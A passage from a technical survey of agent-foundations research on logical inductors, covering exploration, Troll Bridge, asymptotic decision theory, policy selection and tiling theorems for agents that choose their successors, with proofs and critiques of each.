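The usual fix is *exploration*, which means taking each action with a small probability regardless of its estimated value. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes the $10 whenever it assigns that action a probability below some small ε, and does the same for the $5. The market cannot predict when this will happen, because its probability for the $10 stays near the threshold, as in the brain scanner example.

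Some of the contracts on the $10 now come due. Each time, the rich trader must pay a full dollar on contracts it sold for almost nothing, until it can no longer hold the price down. The agent then takes the $10 on all but a fraction ε of rounds.

But once the agent has learned this, it has a reason to stop exploring. With ε at 1%, it earns an average of $9.95 a round, while a successor with the same beliefs and no exploration would earn $10. The exploring agent can see this, so it prefers a successor that doesn't explore, and exploration does not tile. The loss here is 5 cents a round, but if one of the warehouse program's options is to send every van to the wrong city, exploring that option on 1% of 1,000 days means misdirecting the vans on ten days. Garrabrant also objects that even a small chance of a bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Lowering ε reduces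 the loss, but the agent then learns more slowly and divides by a smaller number.

Without exploration, the agent keeps whatever beliefs it has about the actions it doesn't take. If it is too optimistic about an action, it will try the action and find out, but if it is too pessimistic, it won't try the action and so won't find out.

This lack of feedback is especially serious for changes to the agent itself. Suppose a rewritten program would act differently from the present one for ten steps in a row. An agent that explores each step separately, with probability 0.01, will produce that sequence about once in 10^20 attempts. It could instead explore by installing the rewrite, but the new program may never return control, so the agent could no longer correct an overly optimistic estimate of it. One later theorem avoids conditioning by treating utility as a known function of the agent's actions,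 so the agent can recompute the utility other actions would have produced.

### Acting on purpose and acting at random

Another weakness of exploration, as *Predictable Exploration* states, is that the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. This matters because in many problems the outcome depends on what others expect the agent to do.

Garrabrant gives a variant of the $5 and $10 problem in which the agent also receives a large bonus if its own market assigned a high probability to it taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would do best. But the bonus depends on the market price, which is fixed before the agent acts and does not reflect whether the agent is about to explore. So when an agent that usually takes the $5 explores by taking the $10, it still gets the bonus, plus an extra $5. It learns that the $10 is better and switches, the market learns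 to expect this, and the bonus disappears. The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict the agent and imitate it. An occasional random defection goes unpunished, so the agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

The difficulty also arises for reinforcement learning agents. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of each action from experience, in settings where outcomes depend on predictions of the agent's behaviour. They proved that such an agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. "Always take the $5" fails this condition in the bonus problem, because an agent that everyone expects to take the $5 would gain by taking the $10.

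### Troll Bridge

In the bonus problem, exploration gives accurate information about the wrong question. *Troll Bridge*, Demski's write-up of results by Eisenstat, describes a case in which learning and logic together make an agent certain of something that seems absurd. The agent gets +10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying away. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

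In the purely logical version, the "dumb reason" is that the agent's proof system T is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of the form "if I take this action, then U equals this number" and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. Let ψ be "if the agent crosses, then U = −10".

1. Suppose T proves ψ, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also proved that crossing gives 0 or +10.
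3. T then proves two different payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so T is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and U = −10, as ψ states.
5. So T proves □ψ → ψ, and by Löb's theorem it proves ψ.

The agent finds this proof and stays away. Demski concedes that staying away is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it cannot prove its own consistency and so cannot prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the agent's reasoning, which leaves it certain of an explosion if it crosses, when it ought to be unsure what would happen.

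An agent that uses probabilities can also decide badly. Suppose it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and follows a version of the chicken rule: if it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. Otherwise it compares expected utilities. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent had a proof of ψ, its estimate for crossing would be −10, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove ψ. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so the agent would refuse to cross for a gain of 10 even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. A sensible gambler would accept a small chance of being irrational and cross, but this agent gives the explosion probability 1.

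Exploration, like the chicken rule, makes an agent take actions that it would otherwise reject. So in one version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it is exploring. Suppose the agent explores on 1% of rounds, when it flips a coin to decide whether to cross. If it begins with a mild suspicion of the bridge, then in 10,000 rounds it crosses about 50 times, always by exploring, and the bridge blows up every time. In its data, crossing has an average payoff of −10, and more exploring only makes it more confident in that estimate. If it had begun with a mild preference for crossing, it would have crossed safely about 9,900 times and been blown up about 50 times, for an average payoff of about 9.9. In both cases the average is correct for the crossings the agent made. But the suspicious agent has no data on deliberate crossings, each of which would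 have had a payoff of +10.

Something similar could easily happen in a warehouse. If the program tests its new planner on random mornings, when nobody has briefed the drivers, the trials may all fail, even though a planned switch would have worked.

A learner that does no logical reasoning gets past this troll if it starts out optimistic enough, but Demski claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor does not. By the same argument as before, a proof that crossing is bad would mean that the agent crosses only when exploring, which would make crossing bad. The agent may cross safely for a long time, but it eventually finds the proof and stops.

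It is not settled whether this is true of ordinary logical inductors, because *Troll Bridge* omits the proof for this case. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, sketches an argument for a related agent but says he has not checked it in detail. In the comments, Christiano doubts the argument and suggests looking at a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial money wants the agent to cross.

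*Passing Troll Bridge* follows up this suggestion. Its payoffs are 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying away, and a rich "enforcer" trader buys whenever the price of a successful crossing falls below 51 cents. The argument from Löb's theorem works only if the market accepts a proof as soon as it appears, however much money is bet against it. The post therefore caps the number of shares a trader can buy or sell, which lets the enforcer keep the estimate for crossing above 0.5, so the agent keeps crossing.

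This solution has several drawbacks. Some efficient traders can exploit the altered market, so it is not strictly a logical inductor, although the post claims that every theorem of *Logical Induction* can be proved for it. The argument also assumes that news of explosions does not arrive faster than news of safe crossings, and it relies on an unproven claim that a gambler with favourable odds and a much larger bankroll will very probably never fall behind. The post calls the solution "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true one will not use exploration.

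### Optimism about models

*Asymptotic decision theory* (ADT), from late 2016, does not use exploration. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, from 2018, describes an agent with a finite list of models of its environment. Each model is a program that takes a way of choosing actions and outputs a payoff. On each round, the agent does the following.

1. It feeds itself into each model and drops the models whose payoff differs too much from the payoff it expects in reality.
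2. For each remaining model, it estimates the payoff of the best strategy available in that model.
3. It picks the model that promises most and follows the best strategy for it.

If the predicted payoff fails to arrive, the model stops passing the first test, so the method relies on optimistic errors correcting themselves. It also does well when a weaker program predicts the agent. Suppose the predictor puts $1 million in a box if it expects the agent to leave another $1,000 alone. The usual inductor agent learns from exploring that taking the $1,000 always pays, so it takes the money and finds the box empty. ADT can feed "always leave the $1,000" into an accurate model, which predicts the million, and so leave the $1,000 alone.

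Optimism works only with a finite list of models. Suppose a button gives the agent an electric shock, and for every number k there is a model in which the first k presses give shocks and all later ones give a reward. However many shocks the agent has had, some model predicts that the next press will give a reward, so the agent keeps pressing. ADT also treats each decision separately, so it does not naturally handle plans with several steps.

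The 2018 write-up identified an error in the original proof that ADT does at least as well as every strategy on its list. One of ADT's inventors agreed about the error but thought a similar theorem might still hold. The write-up conjectured a replacement, and a month later *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) reported a counterexample. It is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Both drivers are copies of the agent. In one model, changing the agent's move changes both drivers' moves, while in another it changes only one driver's. Both models pass the first test because they agree on what happens when the agent itself is in both cars. The agent keeps going back to the second model, which predicts a higher payoff for driving straight on.

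The problem of missing feedback therefore returns in another form, because ADT can compute what each model predicts for an untaken action but can test the models only on the actions it takes. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, an earlier critique, considers a modified test but suggests that this might turn ADT back into something like the ordinary inductor agent. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, approach rational choice without logical omniscience from a different starting point.

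### Choosing a policy early

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns what an agent has already worked out, and gives the agent a direct reason to modify itself. Suppose the agent knows a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not know. The agent may take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives $100, provided the predictor is confident that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

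The agent always takes the $10, because when the bit is 1 its choice doesn't affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0, and when the bit is 0 there is no bonus to win. If it took the $5 whenever the bit was 0, it would average $57.50. Before it learns the bit, it would therefore want to commit to that policy, which means changing how it decides. *Updateless decision theory* avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Garrabrant saw no way to combine this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a fixed starting point that the agent could return to.

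*Policy selection*, which Demski proposed in December 2017, replaces that starting point with an early day of the same inductor. The agent runs the market to some early day f(n) and uses that day's prices to choose a policy, a program that takes the market's prices on day n and outputs an action. It then runs the market to day n and takes the action the policy prescribes. If the market cannot yet determine the bit on day f(n), the agent can adopt the policy worth $57.50. It can also win the million from the weaker predictor if the predictor has enough time to reproduce the early choice.

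Policy selection still explores, but among policies, so it learns to take the $10 in the original problem. It still seems to fail at Troll Bridge, where choosing a slowly growing f only delays when the early market finds the proof. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it depends entirely on f and he has no principle for choosing it. If f(n) is too early, the prices are not yet sensible, and if it is too late, the agent already knows what it needed to ignore. In a later comment on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use a still earlier market to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra layers may help in particular cases but leave the same trade-off.

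Demski thinks the chosen policy would probably have no reason to replace itself with another that runs about as fast, since it could use the market to predict what the other policy would do and then do that. He gives no proof. He also finds this kind of stability unsatisfying because the agent gets it by fixing its policy early. The agent can still work out which action the policy recommends, but it can no longer reconsider the policy.

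## What has been proved about logical inductors that choose their successors?

A limited tiling theorem covers an agent that acts on a logical inductor's estimates. Under certain assumptions, the agent comes to expect no gain from letting a simpler program make its next few choices. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, dates the write-up to 14 June 2018 and lists it under the pseudonym Diffractor. Diffractor credits the theorem to "Sam" and claims only the discussion of its obstacles. Sam is most likely Sam Eisenstat, whose results Demski wrote up in *Troll Bridge*. The index shows no comments on the post, so there is no sign that anyone checked the proof in public.

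### A utility function the agent can recompute

The agent takes one of two actions, 0 or 1, on each of infinitely many turns. A utility function U assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the infinite sequence of actions. U is computable, and it is continuous in the sense that, for any margin of error, finitely many early actions determine its value to within that margin. For example, the warehouse program might choose each morning between the ring road and the road through town. The first morning's deliveries count for half of its utility, the second morning's for a quarter, and so on.

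The agent knows the formula for U, so it can get feedback on the action it didn't take by putting that action into the formula and computing what it would have been worth. The inductor agents in the previous section had to estimate each action's utility by conditioning on it, which meant dividing by tiny probabilities for actions they rarely took. Giving the agent this formula in effect assumes a solution to the problem of counterfactuals.

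An ordinary logical inductor would struggle even to find the right sentences to price. After 100 turns there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible histories, only one of which describes what the agent has done, and an efficient trader may be unable to work out which. The theorem therefore uses a modified market that gives traders a list of the agent's past actions.

The set-up also has to allow for the shrinking importance of late choices. By turn 21, the warehouse program's remaining choices can change U by at most 2^-20, about one part in a million. All its options then have nearly the same utility, and the differences between them tend to zero whatever the agent does, so a theorem about limits would be true but empty. The proof therefore rescales utility on each turn. Let δ(t) be a computable bound on how much the choices from turn t onward can still change U. The rescaled utility of a sequence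 of actions can be written as:

1/2 + (U(this sequence) − U(the agent's actual sequence)) / 2δ(t).

This number stays between 0 and 1, and it equals 1/2 for the sequence that the agent will in fact follow.

### The theorem

Let Vₜ(h) be the market's estimate on turn t of the rescaled utility of a world in which the actions in h come first and the agent makes all later choices itself. Let p be the agent's actual past. Then Vₜ(p) is the estimate for carrying on as usual, and Vₜ(p, 0) is the estimate for taking action 0 now and carrying on as usual afterwards. The agent takes action 0 if Vₜ(p, 0) ≥ Vₜ(p, 1), and action 1 otherwise.

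Let B be any efficiently computable rule that gives an action bₜ for each turn number t, such as "drive through town every seventh day". The theorem states that for a fixed number of steps c:

Vₜ(p) ≳ Vₜ(p, bₜ, bₜ₊₁, …, b_(t+c−1)).

So in the limit, the agent sees no advantage in letting B make its next c choices before taking back control. (The write-up's formula includes one more action, but its assumption seems to support only c actions.) Unlike the self-trust theorems for logical inductors, which were only about beliefs, this theorem compares ways of choosing.

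The main assumption is that the agent values its own choice as highly as the best action it can choose. Take any past h that matches the agent's real one except perhaps in its last c − 1 actions. Then:

Vₜ(h) ≈ max(Vₜ(h, 0), Vₜ(h, 1)).

If the better road has an estimated value of 0.7 this morning, the agent must also value "I choose a road this morning" at about 0.7. This must hold even for a past in which another rule made the last few choices. The theorem also assumes that the errors in these approximations shrink at a rate bounded by an efficiently computable function.

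### The proof

For a single step, the argument is short.

1. By the main assumption, Vₜ(p) ≈ Vₜ(p, m), where m is the action with the higher estimate.
2. Let x be the action, 0 or 1, that B gives for turn t. Since m has the higher estimate, Vₜ(p, m) ≥ Vₜ(p, x).
3. Traders can run B in time, so the market learns that x and "whatever B gives for turn t" are the same action. Their estimates converge, and Vₜ(p, x) ≈ Vₜ(p, bₜ).

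The agent adds a second step by considering how things will look on turn t + 1. All the estimates below use the scale of turn t.

4. By Theorem 4.12.1, on expected future expectations, today's estimate is about equal to the expected value of tomorrow's: Vₜ(p, bₜ) ≈ Eₜ("Vₜ₊₁(p, bₜ)").
5. On turn t + 1, the single-step argument applies to the past (p, bₜ), and gives Vₜ₊₁(p, bₜ) ≳ Vₜ₊₁(p, bₜ, bₜ₊₁). This is where the proof needs the assumption for a past that the agent did not choose.
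6. Today's expectations of these two later estimates fall in the same order, up to an error that tends to zero.
7. By Theorem 4.12.1 again, Eₜ("Vₜ₊₁(p, bₜ, bₜ₊₁)") ≈ Vₜ(p, bₜ, bₜ₊₁).

Together, these steps give Vₜ(p) ≳ Vₜ(p, bₜ) ≳ Vₜ(p, bₜ, bₜ₊₁). Looking ahead to turn t + 2 adds a third action, and so on up to c. Beyond that, the past contains too many of B's actions for the main assumption to apply. The number c cannot simply grow with time, because longer plans need more of these approximations to hold at once.

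### Does the proof need a rate of convergence?

Step 6 depends on a claim that Diffractor had not checked rigorously. Two later estimates may converge, but the agent has to anticipate the convergence today. Diffractor argues that the gap between them must stay below some efficiently computable sequence that tends to zero, such as 1/t, because otherwise a trader could make unlimited money by buying at the lower estimate and selling at the higher one.

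That argument doesn't work as it stands. Suppose the gap is 2/t on turns 4, 8, 16 and so on, and zero on all other turns. It exceeds 1/t infinitely often, but a trader that trades one share each time gains only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. The trader could trade more shares, but it risks a loss on each trade until the deductive process settles it, so it can raise its stakes only as its winnings grow. These gains shrink too fast for the winnings to grow without limit. The same kind of example works against any other proposed rate, as long as the gaps are rare enough.

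For a fixed c, the proof needs no rate. If the gap tends to zero, then from some turn onward the statement "this turn's gap is below 0.01" is true, and the deductive process can eventually confirm each instance by running the market. By Theorem 4.2.1, the price of the statement tends to 1, even if nobody can tell when it became true. The agent's expected gap is then at most about 0.01 in the limit. The same reasoning works for every smaller positive margin, so the expected gap tends to zero.

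This repair is not in the write-up, and it also makes the theorem's assumption about rates unnecessary. With c fixed, there are only finitely many altered pasts, so if the error for each one tends to zero, the largest error does too.

Another difficulty, harder to settle, is whether Theorem 4.12.1 applies. The theorem relates today's estimates to the later estimates of the same market. But if the agent had followed B on turn t, the traders on turn t + 1 would have received a different list of past actions and might have set different prices. The write-up mentions the different list but doesn't explain why the theorem still applies. The argument would go through if the agent's choice after a hypothetical past were defined by the actual market's prices, but the agent might not really make that choice after such a past.

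### Rules the agent can run in advance

The theorem requires B to use only the turn number, so it doesn't cover the warehouse's new planner, which reads each day's orders. The proof has to replace "whatever B gives" with a definite 0 or 1, and if B responded to its surroundings, the traders would have to simulate those surroundings too.

B also cannot use the inductor's own prices, because on turn t the market cannot compute the prices it will set on turn t + 1. This excludes the successors that matter most, such as a copy of the agent with one bug fixed. The copy would still act on market prices, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either agent to the other.

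The agent can therefore compare itself only with rivals whose actions it can work out beforehand, a restriction the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. Diffractor concedes that this sidesteps nearly all of the hard parts of tiling. The main assumption raises a similar worry about the agent's own choices, because to use it the agent has to turn "I will take an action" into "I will take this particular action". Diffractor doubts that an agent should have to do this when it thinks about its own future.

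### Forgetting, and pointing at oneself

The list of past actions gets longer every turn. The agent could instead remember only the most recent actions and describe everything earlier as "whatever my program did", but the theorem would then cover only about as many steps as the agent remembers.

Suppose the warehouse program remembers only the last three days and is considering following a fixed timetable from Monday to Friday. To evaluate the timetable, it predicts what it will estimate on Saturday. By then it will remember Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and will treat Monday and Tuesday as days on which it made its own choices, even though the timetable would have made them. Saturday's estimates would be about a week that didn't happen, so the program cannot use them to decide what to do on Monday. In general, an agent's later opinion is a poor guide if the agent will have lost information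 it has now.

A description such as "whatever my program did" also causes problems when the program changes. Suppose the formula for utility refers to the actions of version 1 of the warehouse program. After version 1 installs version 2, the new version drives the vans, but the formula still computes what version 1 would have done with them, so the agent would be evaluating a history in which the change never took place. Diffractor fixes this by defining the history through the chain of successors. The first program chooses the first action, the program it hands over to chooses the second, and so on. This is the ordinary history if no program makes any changes, and it still describes what happens if one does.

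### An environment that punishes whatever the agent does

The main assumption fails when the environment predicts the agent, even though choosing the best option would seem to be worth as much as the best option itself. Suppose that on every turn the environment perfectly simulates the agent, then gives a reward of 0 for the action the simulated agent takes and 1 for the other action. The agent always gets 0.

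Let q be the market's probability that the agent takes action 0. Substituting action 0 into the utility formula doesn't change the simulation, which still runs the agent's program. Action 0 therefore pays 1 exactly when the simulated agent takes action 1, so its expected payoff is 1 − q. The expected payoff of action 1 is q. If q were clearly above 1/2, the agent would take action 1, and q would fall as the market learned to predict this. If q were clearly below 1/2, the agent would take action 0, and q would rise. So q settles near 1/2, much like the probability in the brain scanner example. The agent then expects 1/2 from each action but 0 from choosing one of them, because it has seen that the simulated agent takes the same action it does.

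The theorem's assumption and conclusion both fail here. If the environment keeps simulating the old program even after the agent rewrites itself, the rule "always take action 0" is rewarded every time the old program would have taken action 1. The agent expects a reward of 1/2 per turn from this rule and 0 if it stays as it is, so it has a good reason to modify itself, and no tiling theorem should rule that out.

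### Why the agent takes both boxes

In *Newcomb's problem*, the case described earlier, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave another $1,000 alone. The agent in the theorem learns to take the $1,000 as well as the box. When it reviews an earlier round, it puts the other action into the formula. This doesn't change the prediction, because the predictor simulates the agent's program and the formula replaces only the action. Taking the extra money therefore comes out worth $1,000 more, whatever was in the box. The predictor foresees that the agent will take both, so it leaves the box empty.

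The agent follows *causal decision theory*, so it judges an action by its effects and ignores what the action reveals about a prediction somebody has already made. This follows from treating utility as a known function of actions. If utility is instead an unknown number and the agent conditions on its own action, the result is evidential decision theory. Asymptotic decision theory and policy selection correspond to a third form, in which utility is a function of the agent's whole policy.

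Recomputing the past works well in simpler problems. The agent takes the $10 in the $5 and $10 problem and learns to cross Troll Bridge, because whenever it reviews a round in which it chose wrongly, the formula shows that the other action would have led to a better outcome.

Unlike the punishing environment, Newcomb's problem satisfies the main assumption. The agent expects $1,000 from its best action and $1,000 from making its own choice. It expects nothing from the rule "leave the $1,000 alone", because it calculates that the other box would stay empty. The theorem applies, and the agent sees no reason to change, although an agent of another design would get $1 million a round. Philosophers disagree about whether taking both boxes is a mistake, but either way the example shows that an agent may be content with its way of deciding simply because it uses that same way to evaluate the alternatives.

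### Making the successor part of the choice

In the first theorem, a rival can take control for only a few turns. Diffractor's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (7 August 2018) considers permanent changes. On every turn, the agent chooses both an action and the program that will act from the next turn on. That program then makes the same two choices, and so on.

Call the agent's own program M, for maximiser. On turn n, it considers pairs made up of an action x and a successor R, and chooses the pair with the highest value of

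Eₙ(U(past actions, x, then R and its successors) | M takes x).

A chain of maximisers took the past actions, and M can describe those actions without listing them. M chooses its successor from a finite list of programs that are sure to finish in reasonable time, and the list may grow. Before choosing, M works out what it did on the previous turn. It also runs each program on the previous turn's list to see which action and successor that program chooses, and adds those successors to its own list.

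The proof rests on four assumptions, which have to hold exactly and on every turn.

1. M's expected utility for acting equals its expected utility for the pair it chooses, given that it takes that action.
2. The environment is fair: if M learns that it takes an action x, this does not change the expected utility of x followed by a given successor.
3. M can find out what any rival would do next, and can choose the same action and successor itself.
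4. M trusts its next estimate even after conditioning on its present action. If φ states which action M takes on turn n − 1, then Eₙ₋₁("Eₙ(U)" | φ) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ).

If all this holds and ties go to M, a maximiser on the first turn chooses M as its successor on every turn from then on.

*Probabilistic Tiling* illustrates the third assumption with an example in which a fair environment rewards the agent for doing the hamster dance. The agent is fairly sure, but not certain, that it remembers the steps, while another program has them exactly right. Letting that program choose the next move then has a higher expected utility than moving the left arm, even if the program's choice turns out to be moving the left arm. The agent would therefore do better to hand over control, unless it can look up the other program's move and copy it.

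The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that on Monday, M would rather be succeeded by a rival R than by itself, after the same Monday action. On Tuesday, R would take some action y and choose some successor S. If M were in charge on Tuesday instead, it could run R, see y and S, and choose the same pair. M chooses the pair it estimates most highly, so it values its own pair at least as much as y followed by S. By the first assumption, the value of M's own pair is the value of having M in charge. By the second and third, the value of y followed by S is the value of having R in charge. So Tuesday's estimate for M is at least as high as its estimate for R. M can prove this on Monday, so by the fourth assumption Monday's estimate for M must also be at least as high as its estimate for R. This contradicts the supposition that M preferred R.

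On Monday, M doesn't know what either it or R will do on Tuesday. This respects the Vingean principle better than the first theorem, in which the agent had to run its rival in advance. But M must still be able to run every rival a day later, so it has to be more powerful than any of them, which Diffractor does not consider fully satisfactory. The rivals also receive no input from their surroundings.

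The model also leaves out the warehouse program's reason for upgrading. Utility depends only on which actions the agents take, and M loses nothing by running a rival. A successor that found the same schedules in a tenth of the time would be worth no more than M.

### Objections to the assumptions

Diffractor acknowledged that the proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* might have serious problems and hoped that readers would test it hard. In the comments, one reader argued that the fairness assumption was redundant, because a utility function of actions alone cannot depend on how the agent chose them. Diffractor replied that the environment may contain a fixed copy of M and penalise whatever that copy does. Utility is still a function of actions, but when M learns that it takes action x, it lowers its estimate of x's utility. The reader accepted this and restated the assumption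 as a requirement that the agent's uncertainty about utility be uncorrelated with certain facts about what programs output.

The punishing environment is unfair in this sense. Conditioning on the action restores the first assumption, since M expects 0 from either action 0 or action 1 if it takes it, and 0 from acting. But without conditioning, M expects 1/2 from action 0, so the second assumption fails. *Probabilistic Tiling* doesn't treat this as a flaw to fix, because an agent in an unfair environment has an incentive to become something else.

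The sharpest disagreement was over the fourth assumption, which is false for arbitrary φ. The post claims it only where the market is certain to know by turn n whether φ is true. The reader objected that logical inductors never become certain of some true sentences. Diffractor answered that the proof uses only sentences stating which action M has just taken, which M can check by the next turn, but later in the thread reported being less confident in the assumption.

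A version of the assumption does seem to follow from Theorem 4.12.3, the weighted form of the rule that a logical inductor expects no net change in its estimates. If the market will know by the next turn whether φ is true, we can use the next turn's price of φ as the weight, since it will be close to 1 if φ is true and close to 0 if not. The theorem then gives

Eₙ₋₁("U · 1(φ)") ≈ Eₙ₋₁("Eₙ(U) · 1(φ)"),

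and dividing both sides by the probability of φ gives the fourth assumption, approximately. But the division is safe only if that probability stays well above zero, so the assumption is least secure for the actions that M rejects.

Exploration would keep those probabilities up, but it breaks another step of the proof. The argument relies on Tuesday's M choosing the pair with the highest estimate. An exploring M sometimes chooses another, so a rival that never explores could be worth more than M. M's conditional estimates are therefore well defined only if it explores, which the proof doesn't allow, and Diffractor gives no solution to this conflict.

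### Exact equalities and endless delay

Logical inductors satisfy the equalities in this proof only approximately, if at all, and a small error could do permanent damage. Suppose a rival R is worse than M by 0.001, but M's estimate for R is 0.002 too high. M then installs R, which chooses the successors from the next turn on and need never choose M again. The first theorem could tolerate an error that shrinks over time, because it only compares estimates, but here a single mistaken choice of successor can be permanent. Diffractor hopes that errors will not build up, because each agent looks only one turn ahead, but has no proof of this. The post also leaves implicit that M itself must derive the comparison between M and R, so it is not enough for the first two assumptions about M's next estimates to be true; M must be able to prove them.

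The result is also less useful because the list of candidates is finite. The same reader pointed out that every program on the list could be far from optimal.

Diffractor was unsure how M would behave in several well-known problems. One is *Parfit's hitchhiker*, in which a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay once they reach town. By then, the traveller has nothing left to gain by paying. To be rescued, an agent has to base its choice in town on how that choice affects the driver's earlier prediction, and Diffractor did not know whether M would do that.

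In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent has to press a button at some point, and the later it does so, the better. Each agent in the chain may trust its successor to press the button, so that nobody ever does. The first theorem avoids this problem by requiring utility to be continuous. Utility is discontinuous if, for example, pressing the button on turn 1,000 is worth 0.999, pressing it later is worth more, and never pressing it is worth 0. However many turns pass without a press, the final utility could still be close to 1 or equal to 0. *Probabilistic Tiling* has no explicit continuity requirement, and Diffractor left the case for later work.

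## What does a guarantee that holds only in the limit give an agent today?

Most theorems about logical inductors guarantee that some error tends to zero. An agent that installs a permanent successor needs its estimates to be good enough on the day it does so. The usefulness of a guarantee to this agent depends on what it implies about the size of the error on that day.

### Four kinds of guarantee

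Suppose that on day 1,000 the warehouse program can permanently hand over control to its new planner. On a scale from 0 to 1, it estimates the new planner's value at 0.90 and the old one's at 0.88. The estimated advantage is 0.02, so installing the new planner is the right choice as long as the error in that figure is below 0.02.

An *error bound at a stated time* would help the program most. If the error on day 1,000 is guaranteed to be at most 0.01, the true advantage is at least 0.01, and the program can go ahead.

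*Convergence at a known rate* gives the program such a bound for every day. If the error on day t is at most 10/t, it is at most 0.01 on day 1,000. On day 100 the bound would have been 0.1, which is too large, but a program that knew the constant 10 could have calculated that the bound would fall below 0.02 after day 500. If the program knows only that the error is at most C/t for some unknown C, it can tell that waiting twice as long halves the bound, but not whether the bound is small enough on any given day.

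*Convergence without a rate* means that the error eventually stays below any margin we choose, but we don't know when. The error could be 0.5 until day one billion, so we can't conclude anything about it on day 1,000. Waiting doesn't help, because the program can never tell whether it has waited long enough. The guarantee is still useful to a program that makes a similar decision every day and can reverse it, because only finitely many of its estimates will be wrong by 0.02 or more. If the decision is permanent, a single such estimate can cause a mistake that the program can't undo.

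*Convergence of the average error* allows large errors to continue forever, provided they become rare. Suppose the error is 0.5 on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and zero otherwise. After a million days the average error is only 0.0000035, but the error on day 1,000 was still 0.5. Even a known bound on the average doesn't rule out a large error on a particular day. If the average is at most 0.001 over the first 1,000 days, the errors add up to at most 1, and a single day could account for all of it. At most 50 of those days can have an error of 0.02 or more, so a program that picked its installation day at random would hit one of them with a probability of at most 5%. But a program will normally install a successor on a day when the successor looks good, and it may look good because the program is overestimating it.

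### What logical inductors guarantee

The self-trust theorem and related theorems guarantee convergence but give no rate. Garrabrant and colleagues say a market assigns the right probabilities "in a timely manner" if, for every margin, there is a day N after which the price of the n-th sentence on day n is within that margin of the right probability. The definition puts no limit on N, so the market may take a very long time to start getting ahead of the deductive process.

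Some of the other theorems in "Logical Induction" concern averages. Theorem 4.3.6 is about the average, over all the sentences so far, of each sentence's price minus its truth value. If the theory can prove or disprove each of these sentences, the average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. Prices that are too high cancel out prices that are too low, so the average can be exactly zero even when the prices have large errors every day.

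The average error may also never settle. In the paper's example, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the truth of every sentence in a cluster depends on the same remote digit of pi. A price of 0.5 is sensible for each sentence, but if the first 111 are false and the next 1,000 are true, the market's prices will have been too low by about 0.4 on average. Theorem 4.3.8 guarantees that the average error converges to zero when a fast program can determine whether each sentence is true before the market prices the next one. The warehouse program gets this kind of feedback on its daily schedules, but it gets feedback on a permanent change of planner only once, after the change.

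### How long is a day?

A "day" in this theory is one step of the algorithm, and it can involve any amount of computing. Suppose a market publishes on day n the prices that a logical inductor would reach on day 2ⁿ. If the market's deductive process runs ahead in the same way, the market is also a logical inductor, and it converges in far fewer days by doing far more computing on each. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between running time and speed of convergence for logical inductors in general, but leave quantifying it as an open problem. They designed their definitions to make the theorems clear, and even their own algorithm's running time is not fully specified, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

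No computable rule can give the speed of convergence in general (Proposition 5.5.1). To see why, suppose a computable rule f took any sentence φ and margin ε, and gave a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then find out whether any φ is provable by running two searches side by side.

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. Look for a margin ε and a day later than f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

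If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not provable, its price tends to a limit below 1 (Theorem 4.6.2), so the second search eventually succeeds. One of the two always stops, which tells us whether φ has a proof. But no program can decide this for every sentence of a theory strong enough to describe computations, so there is no such rule. This does not rule out a known rate for some narrower family of sentences, such as statements about programs with a known running time.

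A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because spoiling the prices on finitely many days never stops a market from being a logical inductor. If the prices are nonsense for the first million days, a trader can make only a finite profit from them, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profits. A program that runs for less than a million days could therefore contain a logical inductor that never produces a sensible price in that time. The algorithm in the paper may do much better, but an argument for trusting its early prices would have to rely on more than the fact that it is a logical inductor.

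### Small doubts add up

Even a known rate of convergence may not be enough if each successor hands over to another. Suppose the program knows on day t that each handover will lose at most 1/t in utility. These losses can add up, so the bound on the total loss over the next n handovers is n/t, which grows with how far ahead the program looks.

| Number of handovers | Bound on the total loss | The bound on day 10,000 |
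|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10/t | 0.001 |
| √t | 1/√t | 0.01 |
| t | 1 | 1 |
| t² | t | 10,000 |

Utility lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is useless. The program can look further ahead as time passes, but only if the number of handovers grows more slowly than t.

The bound's caution is at least partly justified. If each handover independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a ruinous successor, the chance of ruin would be about 63% after 10,000 handovers and nearly 100% after 100 million.

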